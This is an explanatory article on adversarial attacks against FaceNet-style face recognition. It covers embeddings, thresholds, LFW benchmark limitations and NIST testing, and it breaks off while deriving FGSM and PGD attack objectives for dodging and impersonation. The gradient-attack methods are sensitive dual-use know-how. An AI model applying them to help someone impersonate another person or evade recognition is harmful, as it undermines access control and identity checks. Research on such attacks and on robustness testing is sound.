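# Adversarial attacks on face recognition: FaceNet-style embedding models and the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark

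## How a FaceNet-style system decides who someone is

Face recognition automatically matches a face image to a person. Phones use it to unlock, payment apps to approve a transfer, and border gates to compare a traveller with a passport photo. Most current systems use a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants (the weights) are learned from large collections of labelled photographs. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the picture, or to the face in front of the camera, that makes the network fail to recognise the person or mistake them for somebody else. The change can be so small that a human viewer notices nothing odd.

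Much of the research on these attacks uses FaceNet-style networks. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) developed FaceNet at Google to turn a face photograph into a short vector of numbers, called an embedding. They trained the network to place embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart. The system then recognises someone by measuring the distances between embeddings. Other programmers later built public versions, and "FaceNet" in attack papers usually refers to one of these. Researchers usually test on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of face photographs from the web.

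*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes two face recognition tasks. Verification (1:1) checks whether two face images show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification (1:N) searches a gallery of enrolled people for the person in one image, as a watchlist camera does.

### From photograph to network input

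Suppose a camera at an office door photographs a woman who works there. A detector first finds her face, draws a box around it and locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The software then aligns the face. In the simplest form of alignment, as Kilany and Mahfouz describe it, the software rotates and scales the picture until the eyes are in standard positions, so the network no longer has to handle every tilt of the head. Schroff and colleagues raised their accuracy on LFW from 98.87% to 99.63% by adding an alignment step.

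The public versions of FaceNet use a detector called MTCNN (multi-task cascaded convolutional network) and resize the cropped face to 160 by 160 pixels, or 76,800 numbers with three colour values per pixel. They then rescale the pixel values, which normally run from 0 to 255. For one of the public models, OpenVINO (2018), a toolkit for running trained networks, specifies subtracting 127.5 and dividing by 128, which puts the values between roughly −1 and 1.

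The network's accuracy depends on the rescaling rule. David Sandberg, who wrote the best-known public version, compared two rules on one trained network in his wiki page *Training using the VGGFace2 dataset*. The network got 0.35% of LFW pairs wrong with the rule used in training and 1.13% wrong with the other, on the same photographs. Anyone comparing two experiments on "the same" FaceNet should therefore check how the images were prepared as well as which model was used.

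### Inception blocks and the residual version

The network that processes those 76,800 numbers is convolutional. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies its weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The results from each filter form a new map of the image, called a channel, and the next layer applies its own filters to all the channels together. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to larger patterns.

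Small filters pick up fine texture, and large ones cover more of the face. An Inception block uses several sizes at once, so the network's designer doesn't have to choose one for each layer. *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016) describes the block as running 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood, then stacking all the resulting channels into one output. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the design in GoogLeNet, a network with nine such blocks. GoogLeNet's first block produces 256 channels: 64 from the 1×1 filters, 128 from the 3×3 filters, 32 from the 5×5 filters and 32 from the pooling path.

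Large filters over many channels need many weights, so the block first reduces the number of channels with 1×1 filters. The 5×5 path of that first block receives 192 channels, and applying thirty-two 5×5 filters to them directly would need 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet instead reduces the 192 channels to 16 (192 × 16 = 3,072 weights) and runs the 5×5 filters on those (5 × 5 × 16 × 32 = 12,800 weights). The total is 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many.

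The public FaceNet versions use a later variant, Inception-ResNet-v1. It adds a shortcut around each block. If $x$ is the block's input and $F(x)$ the output of the parallel paths, the block passes on

$$y = x + F(x)$$

so the paths only have to learn a correction to $x$. (A final 1×1 convolution brings $F(x)$ to the same number of channels as $x$; otherwise the sum would make no sense.) The benefit shows up in training. Training works backwards from the error, computing how much each weight contributed to it, and in a deep network that signal can fade on its way to the early layers. The derivative of $x + F(x)$ contains a constant term of 1 from the shortcut, so part of the signal gets through whatever $F$ does. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016), which introduced the variant, reports a dramatic gain in training speed, at a computing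 cost for v1 similar to that of the earlier Inception-v3. The gain is mostly one of speed: the plain Inception-v4 recognised images about as well as Inception-ResNet-v2, the larger of the two residual versions.

Google's own paper tested several networks, some with Inception blocks and some without. Its often-quoted 99.63% on LFW came from one without.

### Comparing two embeddings

After the last block the network averages its channels over the whole image and reduces them to a vector $z$, which has 512 entries in the current public models. The final step divides $z$ by its own length:

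$$e = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

Every embedding $e$ therefore has length 1. All embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, and two faces can differ only in direction.

In a simplified example where embeddings have two numbers instead of 512, the door camera's photo of the employee has the embedding $a = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, and her enrolment photo has $b = (0.8,\ 0.6)$. The squared distance between them is $(-0.2)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. Their cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the inner product, is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. A stranger with embedding $c = (0.96,\ -0.28)$ has a squared distance of 1.296 from $a$ and a cosine similarity of 0.352 with it.

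The two measures carry the same information, because for unit vectors

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, a \cdot b$$

Squared distance runs from 0 (same direction) to 4 (opposite directions), while the cosine runs from 1 down to −1. The two measures are no longer equivalent if someone alters the vectors after normalisation. Sandberg's LFW test subtracts the average embedding from the vectors before comparing them, so they no longer have length 1, and his results for the two measures differ slightly.

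The system now needs a threshold, either a similarity above which it declares a match or an equivalent distance below which it does. Schroff and colleagues used a squared distance of 1.1 as an illustration and found that 1.242 worked best on LFW. These correspond to cosine similarities of 0.45 and about 0.38. Either threshold admits the employee (squared distance 0.08) and rejects the stranger (1.296). Both allow large distances because two photographs of one person may differ greatly in lighting, pose and age.

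How strict the threshold should be depends on which error costs more. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts as one person. For a distance threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{FMR}(t) = \frac{\text{number of different-person pairs with squared distance} \le t}{\text{number of different-person pairs}}$$

Schroff and colleagues call this ratio the false accept rate. Lowering $t$ reduces it but also makes the system reject more people who are who they claim to be. At an FMR of 0.001 on LFW, Sandberg's VGGFace2 model still accepted about 98% of the same-person pairs. An FMR of 0.001 also means that a zero-effort impostor, someone who presents an unaltered face, succeeds once in a thousand tries.

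Searching a gallery raises the risk of a false match because the system compares the face with many people. If each comparison had an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a false match, a stranger would match at least one person in a gallery of 100 with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, close to 10%, and in a gallery of 1,000 with probability 63%. Real comparisons are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the risk still grows with the gallery, which is why identification systems need much stricter thresholds than a phone does.

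### Two ways to train the network

Photographs of one person should end up close together because of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can. Google's FaceNet and the public versions use different losses.

Google used the triplet loss. A triplet consists of an anchor photo $x^a$, a second photo $x^p$ of the same person (the positive) and a photo $x^n$ of someone else (the negative). Writing $e(x)$ for the embedding of photo $x$,

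$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\ \lVert e(x^a_i) - e(x^p_i) \rVert^2 - \lVert e(x^a_i) - e(x^n_i) \rVert^2 + \alpha \right)$$

The margin $\alpha$ is the minimum gap that training tries to create between the two distances, and Google set it to 0.2. In the door example, the employee's two photos and the stranger give $0.08 - 1.296 + 0.2$, which is negative, so the loss is zero and the triplet doesn't change the model. A lookalike with embedding $(0.28,\ 0.96)$ has a squared distance of 0.128 from the anchor. This is farther than the employee's second photo, but by less than the margin, so the loss is $0.08 - 0.128 + 0.2 = 0.152$. Training will push the lookalike away and pull the employee's two photos together.

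In most random triplets, the negative is already farther from the anchor than the positive is by more than the margin. These triplets contribute nothing to training, so the choice of triplets matters a lot. Schroff and colleagues searched large batches for negatives that were farther from the anchor than the positive, but by less than the margin. Always choosing the closest negative could cause the network to collapse early in training and give every face the same output.

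The other approach treats training as a naming exercise. A classification head, one extra layer on top of the network, holds a weight vector $w_k$ for each person $k$ in the training set and computes a score, the logit, as an inner product:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

where $b_k$ is a constant for that person. (In the public code the head reads $z$, the vector before normalisation, so its length counts here as well as its direction.) The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct person $y$ received:

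$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{softmax}} = -\log p_y$$

The $e$ in this formula is the constant 2.718…, not an embedding. With three people and logits of 2, 1 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The loss is 0.46 if the first person is the right answer and 1.96 if the third is. Training raises the inner product between each photo's vector and its own person's weight vector and lowers the inner products with the other weight vectors, so the vectors for one person's photos come to point in similar directions. After training, the user can discard the head and keep the embedding.

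Schroff and colleagues had argued against this approach. They wrote that it is indirect, because one has to hope that a vector trained to identify one set of people will also separate people outside that set, and that the vectors tended to have thousands of dimensions. In practice, such vectors have separated new people rather well. Sandberg, whose README presents his code as an implementation of Google's paper, got his best results with the softmax loss and a vector of 512 numbers.

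### Closed-set and open-set systems

The classification head can also be kept and used to recognise faces. In *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition against attacks, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) call this a closed-set system, meaning that everyone it will be shown is on a fixed list and in the training data. To identify a face, the system computes a logit for each person on the list and outputs the person with the largest. To verify a pair, it identifies both faces and checks whether the identities match. In their experiments, the list has 100 people and the head is a final layer with 100 outputs.

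On its own, such a system always names someone on its list, because any image, even one of a stranger, a cartoon or a wall, produces 100 logits, one of which is the largest. The designer can add a reject rule, such as "answer *unknown* if the top probability is below 0.9", but softmax probabilities are an unreliable basis for it. They depend only on the differences between logits, so a face that resembles nobody on the list can still be named with high confidence. For example, logits of −3, −4 and −4.5 give exactly the same probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 as the logits of 2, 1 and 0.5 above, although every logit is much lower.

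An open-set system drops the classification head and compares embeddings against a threshold, as in the door example. It can handle people who never appeared in its training data, so enrolling a new employee only requires storing one more embedding. It can also return "no match" for a stranger, whose embedding may be too far from every stored one. Verification on a phone or at a border has to work this way, because no manufacturer could retrain a network for each new customer. Closed-set systems suit a small, stable group, and researchers like them because success is easy to count.

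Because of this distinction, an attack result on one kind of system does not automatically hold for the other, even when both contain the same network. To fool a 100-way head, an attacker must raise one logit above the 99 others, while fooling an open-set system requires bringing an embedding within a fixed distance of a stored one.

### Which FaceNet?

*Resnet V1 trained by David Sandberg*, a page from the Swiss research institute Idiap, notes that Google published neither its trained FaceNet model nor its training data. Idiap regards Sandberg's code as the closest open-source implementation. Sandberg lists his two 2018 models in the README of his repository, *Face Recognition using Tensorflow*. A second repository, *Face Recognition Using Pytorch*, ports both to PyTorch. Its author copied the weights layer by layer and found the outputs identical on test inputs, so for most purposes the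 two repositories hold the same networks.

| Model | Network | Embedding size | Training loss | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FaceNet, 2015 | several, some with Inception blocks | 128 | triplet | private; 100 to 200 million faces of about 8 million people |
| Sandberg, May 2017 | Inception-ResNet-v1 | 128 | softmax plus centre loss | MS-Celeb-1M |
| Sandberg, April 2018 (20180408-102900) | Inception-ResNet-v1 | 512 | softmax | CASIA-WebFace; 453,453 faces of 10,575 people |
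| Sandberg, April 2018 (20180402-114759) | Inception-ResNet-v1 | 512 | softmax | VGGFace2, training part; 8,631 people |

Centre loss is an extra term that pulls each vector towards the average for its person. The public training sets consist of photographs from the internet. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) compiled CASIA-WebFace, which they described as about 500,000 images of 10,000 people, because the groups with the best results at the time all trained on private collections. Sandberg's image count is somewhat lower because it includes only the images that remained after face detection. Sandberg notes that he did not remove people who also appear in LFW from VGGFace2, so the network had already been trained to identify some of the people in the test.

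The public models thus differ from Google's in loss, embedding size and data, and researchers sometimes confuse them. Tong and colleagues name the PyTorch repository as their source for "FaceNet" and correctly give its training data as CASIA-WebFace, but they list its loss as triplet. According to Sandberg's README, the loss was softmax. The mistake is understandable, since Google's paper used triplets and Sandberg's repository includes a script for triplet training. It does not affect their measurements, because they downloaded the actual weights and attacked those. However, triplet loss cannot explain a weakness of the network they attacked, because that network was not trained with it. The loss also affects what an attacker can do. A softmax-trained model comes with a classification head, and the PyTorch version can output its 8,631 or 10,575 logits, whereas a network trained only on triplets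 has no outputs for specific people.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An attacker may want the system to fail to recognise the person shown, which is called dodging, or to recognise them as a chosen other person, which is called impersonation. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, consider dodging easier because any wrong answer is enough. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and "targeted" usually means impersonation.

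Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's internals, including its weights, to calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attack works without them. The attacker may send the system many pictures and study its outputs, or may prepare the attack on a surrogate model of their own and rely on transfer, since a picture that fools one network often fools another. Tong and colleagues also consider intermediate cases, in which the attacker knows only the training data or only the network's architecture. Anyone can download the weights of the public FaceNet models, so white-box attacks on them need no special access.

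Most experiments also limit how much the attacker can change the picture. A perturbation bound of 8/255, for example, allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The measure of a successful attack depends on the kind of system. If the system uses a threshold, an impersonator only has to bring the distance to the target's embedding within that threshold, not reproduce the embedding. The stranger in the door example stood at a squared distance of 1.296 and the threshold was 1.242, so reducing the squared distance by 0.054 would open the door. The FMR is the natural baseline for judging such an attack. If unaltered strangers get in once in a thousand tries and altered pictures get in half the time, the alteration has multiplied the chance of acceptance by 500. A closed-set system without a reject rule has no such baseline for strangers, because it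 gives every stranger somebody's name even without an attack.

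## The Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark and what it can show

To measure how often a system accepts unaltered photographs of strangers, an experimenter needs reliably labeled photographs of many people. Researchers who study FaceNet-style models usually take them from Labeled Faces in the Wild, which a group at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, released in 2007. Most earlier collections came from laboratories, where researchers controlled the lighting, pose and background. The Massachusetts group wanted photographs taken for purposes other than face recognition.

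### From news photographs to named faces

Huang, Ramesh and colleagues built the set, described in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007), from captioned news photographs that Tamara Berg and others at Berkeley had gathered from the web. The Berkeley group had matched names to faces automatically and got 77% of them right. That is far too low for a test set, so Huang's group in Massachusetts named the faces again by hand.

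The benchmark's creators first ran the Viola-Jones detector, a face finder that predates deep networks, on every picture. An operator threw out the detections that were not faces. They then named each remaining face from its caption or from general knowledge, and dropped those they could not name. They also removed duplicates, including copies of one photograph that different websites had cropped or compressed differently. They enlarged the detector's box around each face by a factor of 2.2 and resized the resulting crop to 250 by 250 pixels.

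The creators' page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, reports 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 1,680 have two or more photographs. The other 4,069 have one each.

LFW is "wild" compared with a laboratory collection, but most of its faces are frontal and reasonably lit. The Viola-Jones detector used to build it mostly finds faces that look towards the camera, so LFW has few side views and few faces seen from above or below. It also has few news photographs taken in very poor light.

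### Six thousand pairs

The standard LFW test is verification, in which a program compares two photographs and may use nothing else. The test has 6,000 pairs, divided into ten groups called folds. According to Liao, Lei and colleagues (2014), each fold has 300 matched pairs (same person) and 300 mismatched pairs (different people). No person appears in more than one fold.

To make a matched pair, Huang and colleagues picked a person at random from those with at least two photographs, then picked two of that person's photographs. Someone with fifty photographs was as likely to be picked as someone with two, which kept a few heads of state from dominating the test. To make a mismatched pair, they picked two people at random and one photograph of each.

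For each fold, the experimenter sets the threshold using the other nine and then counts the correct decisions. If $p_i$ is the percentage correct on fold $i$, the reported accuracy and its standard error are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i, \qquad SE = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10}(p_i-\hat\mu)^2}{9}}$$

Huang and colleagues point out that the standard error is slightly too small because any two of the ten training sets share most of their data. They also supplied a separate split of the images, View 1, for trying out ideas, and asked researchers to run the ten-fold test (View 2) only for final results, ideally once.

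The original rules assumed that researchers would train on LFW itself, but researchers soon stopped doing so. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) updated the first report in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, sorting results into six protocols by training data. The strictest allows no information about who is who, while the most permissive, "unrestricted with labeled outside data", allows any number of named faces from elsewhere. FaceNet-style networks fall under the most permissive protocol. Even under that protocol, nobody in an LFW test set may appear in the training data. Sandberg did not remove such people from VGGFace2, so he did not strictly meet this rule, and his LFW scores may be a little higher than the same network would get on people absent from its training data.

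### Why attack researchers adopted it

Researchers use LFW partly for practical reasons. It is free, and the whole set is a 173-megabyte download. The pairs are fixed, so two groups can attack the same ones. Because FaceNet-style networks train on larger collections such as CASIA-WebFace, all of LFW is available for testing.

The other reason is that the networks now make almost no mistakes on it. The two scores of Google's FaceNet, 98.87% and 99.63%, mean about 68 and 22 wrong answers in 6,000. Kilany and Mahfouz put today's best scores above 99.8%, or fewer than 12 wrong answers. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2016) already described results on LFW as near perfect and better than human performance. In a survey from the same year, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues counted more than 50 papers that had improved on the benchmark in some respect.

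A saturated benchmark like LFW is nearly useless for building a better network, but it is convenient for testing attacks. Tong and colleagues, for instance, define attack success as one minus accuracy. This counts ordinary mistakes as successes for the attacker, so the figure is only meaningful if the network makes hardly any of them. When a network that gets 99.6% of clean LFW pairs right drops to 40% on altered ones, we can attribute the drop to the attack.

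The error rate without an attack is not always negligible. At a false match rate of 0.001, Sandberg's VGGFace2 model rejects about 2% of matched pairs with no attack, so a dodging attack that did nothing would appear to succeed about 2% of the time. Careful papers report this baseline alongside the attack's success rate.

Attack papers use LFW in three main ways, and their percentages are not interchangeable.

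The simplest way to test attacks with LFW is to keep the standard pairs and alter one photograph in each. Matched pairs test dodging, in which the attacker wants the system to reject a true match, and mismatched pairs test impersonation. Researchers have also published altered copies of LFW faces, such as TALFW, and a 2025 defence competition also drew on LFW.

Other experimenters build a small gallery. Tong and colleagues picked 100 frontal photographs at random, one per person, and used another 100 photographs of the same people as the gallery. They declared a match when the cosine similarity exceeded a threshold set for a false match rate of 0.001. With 100 test photographs, each one accounts for one percentage point of the result.

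The third use is to train a classification head on LFW, for which the dataset is poorly suited. A head needs several photographs of each person it classifies, but the 1,680 people with more than one photograph have only about five and a half on average. The experimenter has to set a minimum number of photographs and discard everyone below it, which leaves a short list of the most photographed public figures. The scikit-learn library, as documented in *The Labeled Faces in the Wild face recognition dataset*, supports this kind of task alongside the standard pairs. The task departs from the original design, in which Huang and colleagues kept the people in the training and test sets apart so that nobody could build a model of a person in the test. Tong and colleagues took 181 photographs per person from VGGFace2 for their 100-person heads, so their closed-set results are not LFW results, although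 the same paper also includes a test on LFW.

### How small an error rate LFW can measure

LFW has 3,000 mismatched pairs. Suppose a network wrongly accepts none of them. Its true FMR need not be zero, since a rare error could easily fail to turn up in 3,000 tries. If the true rate is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no false match is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

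$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

So a system could score perfectly on LFW and still let in one stranger in a thousand. By the same calculation, supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pairs without an error, and supporting a claim of 1 in a million would take about three million.

Even an FMR of 0.001, which many papers use, is at the edge of what LFW can measure. It allows only three false matches in 3,000 pairs of different people, so the three or so most similar-looking pairs determine the threshold. If exactly three pairs are falsely matched, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. The true uncertainty is probably larger because some people appear in several pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent.

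High accuracy can also hide a high FMR. Accuracy counts false matches and false non-matches together, and it is measured at the threshold that gives the fewest total errors, which a security system would rarely choose. If, for illustration, half of FaceNet's 22 errors were false matches, then it wrongly matched 11 of 3,000 pairs of different people, or about 1 in 270. When the best scores were around 97%, Liao objected that the false accept rate at such a score might be as high as 3%, and that the standard test has too few impostor pairs to measure low rates reliably.

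His group responded with BLUFR, a protocol that uses all 13,233 images instead of the fixed pairs. These images form about 87.5 million pairs, nearly all of them mismatched, which is in principle enough to study very small false match rates. The extra pairs help less than their number suggests, because they come from the same 5,749 people, and one person whose face resembles many others can produce thousands of false matches.

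The mismatched pairs are also easy. Two people picked at random from LFW will often differ in sex, age or skin colour, so a network hardly needs a good embedding to tell them apart. Fine-grained LFW (FGLFW), a variant linked from LFW's own page, replaces the random pairs with 3,000 similar-looking pairs selected by crowd workers, on the grounds that a determined impostor would look for a victim who resembles them. The choice of pairs also matters for attack papers. A threshold that accepts one random stranger in a thousand will accept a higher proportion of lookalikes, and it is easier for an impersonation attack to meet than a threshold chosen with lookalikes in mind.

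LFW can still be used to measure the attacks themselves, which tend to succeed often or not at all. With 3,000 pairs, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. With 100 photographs, as in the gallery of Tong and colleagues, the margin is about 10 points, so a difference between 50% and 55% could easily be due to chance.

An attack's success rate on LFW may not carry over to a real system. An attack that raises the cosine similarity just past a threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 may fall well short of a threshold set for 1 in a million, and the second threshold cannot be estimated from LFW's standard pairs. Readers can check an attack against a stricter system if the paper reports the similarities and not only the share above one threshold.

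### Wrong labels and missing people

Some of LFW's labels are wrong. The creators list seven pairs in the ten-fold test that are labelled as matched but show different people. The text above the list still gives the total as six, but they added another pair in January 2018. One photograph labelled as the skier Janica Kostelic, for example, is of her rival Anja Paerson. The creators left the errors in and ask researchers not to correct them, because earlier results had been scored with them in place.

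The seven labeling errors in the benchmark's 6,000 pairs mattered little in 2007, but they now account for a good part of the best networks' remaining errors. A program that judged every pair correctly would disagree with those seven labels and score 99.88%, so differences between networks that score above 99.8% may reflect the labels more than the networks. The labeling errors have a tiny effect on attack results, since seven of 3,000 matched pairs is about 0.2%.

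The choice of people matters more. According to its creators, LFW has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80, relatively few women, and few or no people from many ethnic groups. The set is too small for firm conclusions about any subgroup. An attack that works on 90% of LFW faces might work better or worse on teenage girls or on men over 80, and reanalyzing LFW could not show which.

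LFW's creators warn in particular against drawing commercial conclusions from it. They write that they published it to help research on verification, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". They also caution that performance in identification (1:N) is very difficult to predict from performance in verification. The same caution applies to attack results, so a 60% impersonation rate on LFW pairs is not an estimate of how often the same attack would fool a watchlist camera.

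### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), the set of tests that vendors and government buyers follow most closely. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on sequestered photographs, which the developers have never seen. Huang and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that a sequestered test set best protects against tuning a program to the test, but they made all of LFW public for practical reasons.

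NIST also tests at much lower error rates. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press report on the March 2026 results, says the verification test has a default FMR of one in a million and includes more than 350 algorithms. At a fixed FMR, NIST ranks algorithms by their false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, which covers the October and November 2026 updates, reports that four developers share the lead on police mugshots, with an FNMR of 0.20% at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. At that FMR, a system would make an average of 0.03 false matches on LFW's 3,000 mismatched pairs.

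Error rates also depend on the kind of photograph, which a single LFW accuracy figure does not show. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that in the September results, the best algorithms missed 0.06% of true matches between two visa photographs and 0.14% between a visa photograph and one taken at the border. Between a kiosk photograph and a border photograph, one algorithm missed 0.53% and the other leading entries missed between 3.7% and 4%.

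NIST's tests can also still distinguish weak algorithms from strong ones, which LFW no longer can. From 30 November 2026, a developer new to the identification test must first submit an algorithm with an FNMR of 2.5% or less at an FMR of one in a million, on pairs of visa and border photographs. About three in ten of the algorithms with a published result do not meet this threshold, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

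These evaluations can't replace LFW in attack research. They measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a low error rate is no evidence that an algorithm resists altered ones. An attacker also needs access to a photograph to alter it, and sequestering the test photographs prevents that access.

### Newer face sets in attack papers

Recent attack papers often use CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, two public collections of high-quality face images, alongside or instead of LFW. One likely reason is that many new attacks use image generators to redraw part of the face, and LFW's 250-pixel images are small for this. In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) work at 768 by 768 pixels. They take 1,000 source faces of different people from each collection, divide them into five groups of 200 and try to make each group match one target person. They adopted this set-up from attack papers of 2024 and 2025, so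 results from several research teams are at least roughly comparable.

Ahmadieh and Karimian use larger images, but their test is not stricter. They set each network's threshold at an FMR of 0.01, which is ten times as lenient as the one Tong and colleagues used on LFW and 10,000 times as lenient as NIST's default. They also report how often the unaltered faces matched the targets. At that threshold the rate should be about 1%, but it ranges from 0.8% for FaceNet on CelebA-HQ to 13.6% for MobileFace on the same images. There were only five targets, so one who resembles many of the source faces could raise the rate. The threshold may also have been set on a different kind of photograph. In either case, the attack's gain has to be measured from the reported match rate for unaltered faces, not from the nominal FMR.

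Another limitation of the newer set-up is that, in Ahmadieh and Karimian's formulas, the photograph of the target that steers the attack is also the one the system compares the result with. A real system would normally hold a different photograph, taken on another day, which is harder to match. LFW has at least two photographs for each of 1,680 people, so an experimenter can give one to the attacker and the other to the system.

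## Attacking FaceNet with a classification head: the FACESEC experiments

Attacks on FaceNet-style models mostly reuse the calculation that trained them. During training, the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. For a 160 by 160 colour image, this gives 76,800 numbers, one per colour value. The sign of each number gives the direction to change that value, and its size shows how much the change would affect the loss.

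In FACESEC (2021), Tong and colleagues ran such attacks on FaceNet with and without a classification head, and varied how much the attacker knew about the target.

### One step along the gradient

Write $x$ for the image, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, $J$ for the loss and $g$ for its gradient with respect to $x$. If the attacker adds a small change $\delta$, the loss becomes approximately

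$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\, \delta_i$$

Under a perturbation bound $\epsilon$, no $\delta_i$ may be larger than $\epsilon$ in either direction. The sum is then greatest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, which makes it $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, as Vakhshiteh and colleagues recount:

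$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true identity, so the step makes the correct answer less likely. To impersonate someone, the attacker computes the loss for the target's identity and steps in the opposite direction.

Every colour value moves by the full bound, however small its gradient, and the contributions add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a score depends on the pixels in an exactly linear way, with an average gradient of 0.001 in absolute size, and that the bound is 8/255. The score then moves by

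$$76{,}800 \times 0.001 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 2.4$$

If the score is the employee's logit minus a colleague's, a score of 2 falls to −0.4, and the system identifies the employee as the colleague. A typical colour value contributes only about 0.00003 to this change of 2.4. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the gradients had the same size and each colour value were raised or lowered at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.009.

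A real network is close to linear only over short distances. The gradient gives the slope at the original image, but that slope changes as the pixels change, because units inside the network switch on or off. Cosine similarity also cannot rise by 2.4, because it only ranges from −1 to 1, and a colour value of 250 cannot go up by 8, because the maximum is 255.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, compared one-step and multi-step attacks on a public FaceNet model, with full access to its weights. For each LFW pair, they found the smallest perturbation bound at which the attack crossed the match threshold. The median bound for the one-step attack was 1.75 out of 255 for dodging and 2.14 for impersonation. For an attack that took 20 small steps, the medians were 1.17 and 1.31. The one-step attack needed a bound about 50% larger for dodging and 63% larger for impersonation, so the linear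 approximation was already noticeably inaccurate at changes of one or two levels out of 255.

### Many small steps

The remedy is to recompute the gradient after each small step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this while keeping the image within the bound:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$. The clip operation, which is the "projection" in the name, returns any value that has strayed too far to the nearest allowed one. Take a colour value of 120, a bound of 8 and a step of 1. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value climbs to 128 in eight steps and stays there, because the clip undoes the ninth. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves back down, a correction that FGSM cannot make. (For impersonation, the plus sign before $\alpha$ becomes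 a minus and $y$ becomes the target's identity.)

PGD usually starts from a random point within the bound, and Kilany and Mahfouz describe repeating the search from several random points to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. Yang and colleagues found that the method performed similarly on face models with and without the random start, so they reported only the version without it. Neither version is guaranteed to find the best possible change, so if PGD fails on an image, a successful change within the bound may still exist.

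FACESEC used 40 steps and a bound of 8/255, six to seven times the median perturbation that Yang and colleagues' 20-step attack needed on FaceNet. Near-total success was therefore to be expected for an attacker with full access, so the results for attackers who know less are more informative.

### Four objectives

The quantity in place of $J$ depends on the system and on what the attacker wants. Tong and colleagues set out four cases, all subject to the same bound on $\delta$:

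| System | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | maximise $\ell(S(x+\delta),\, y)$ | minimise $\ell(S(x+\delta),\, y_t)$ |
| Open-set | maximise $d(S(x+\delta),\, S(x^*))$ | minimise $d(S(x+\delta),\, S(x^*_t))$ |

$S$ is the system under attack. In the closed-set row, $\ell$ is the softmax loss from training, $y$ is the true identity and $y_t$ is the target's identity. In the open-set row, $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity, $x^*$ is the stored photograph of the person shown and $x^*_t$ is the stored photograph of the target.

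With a head, the attacker works on the logits. The derivative of the target's loss with respect to the logit $s_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y_t]$$

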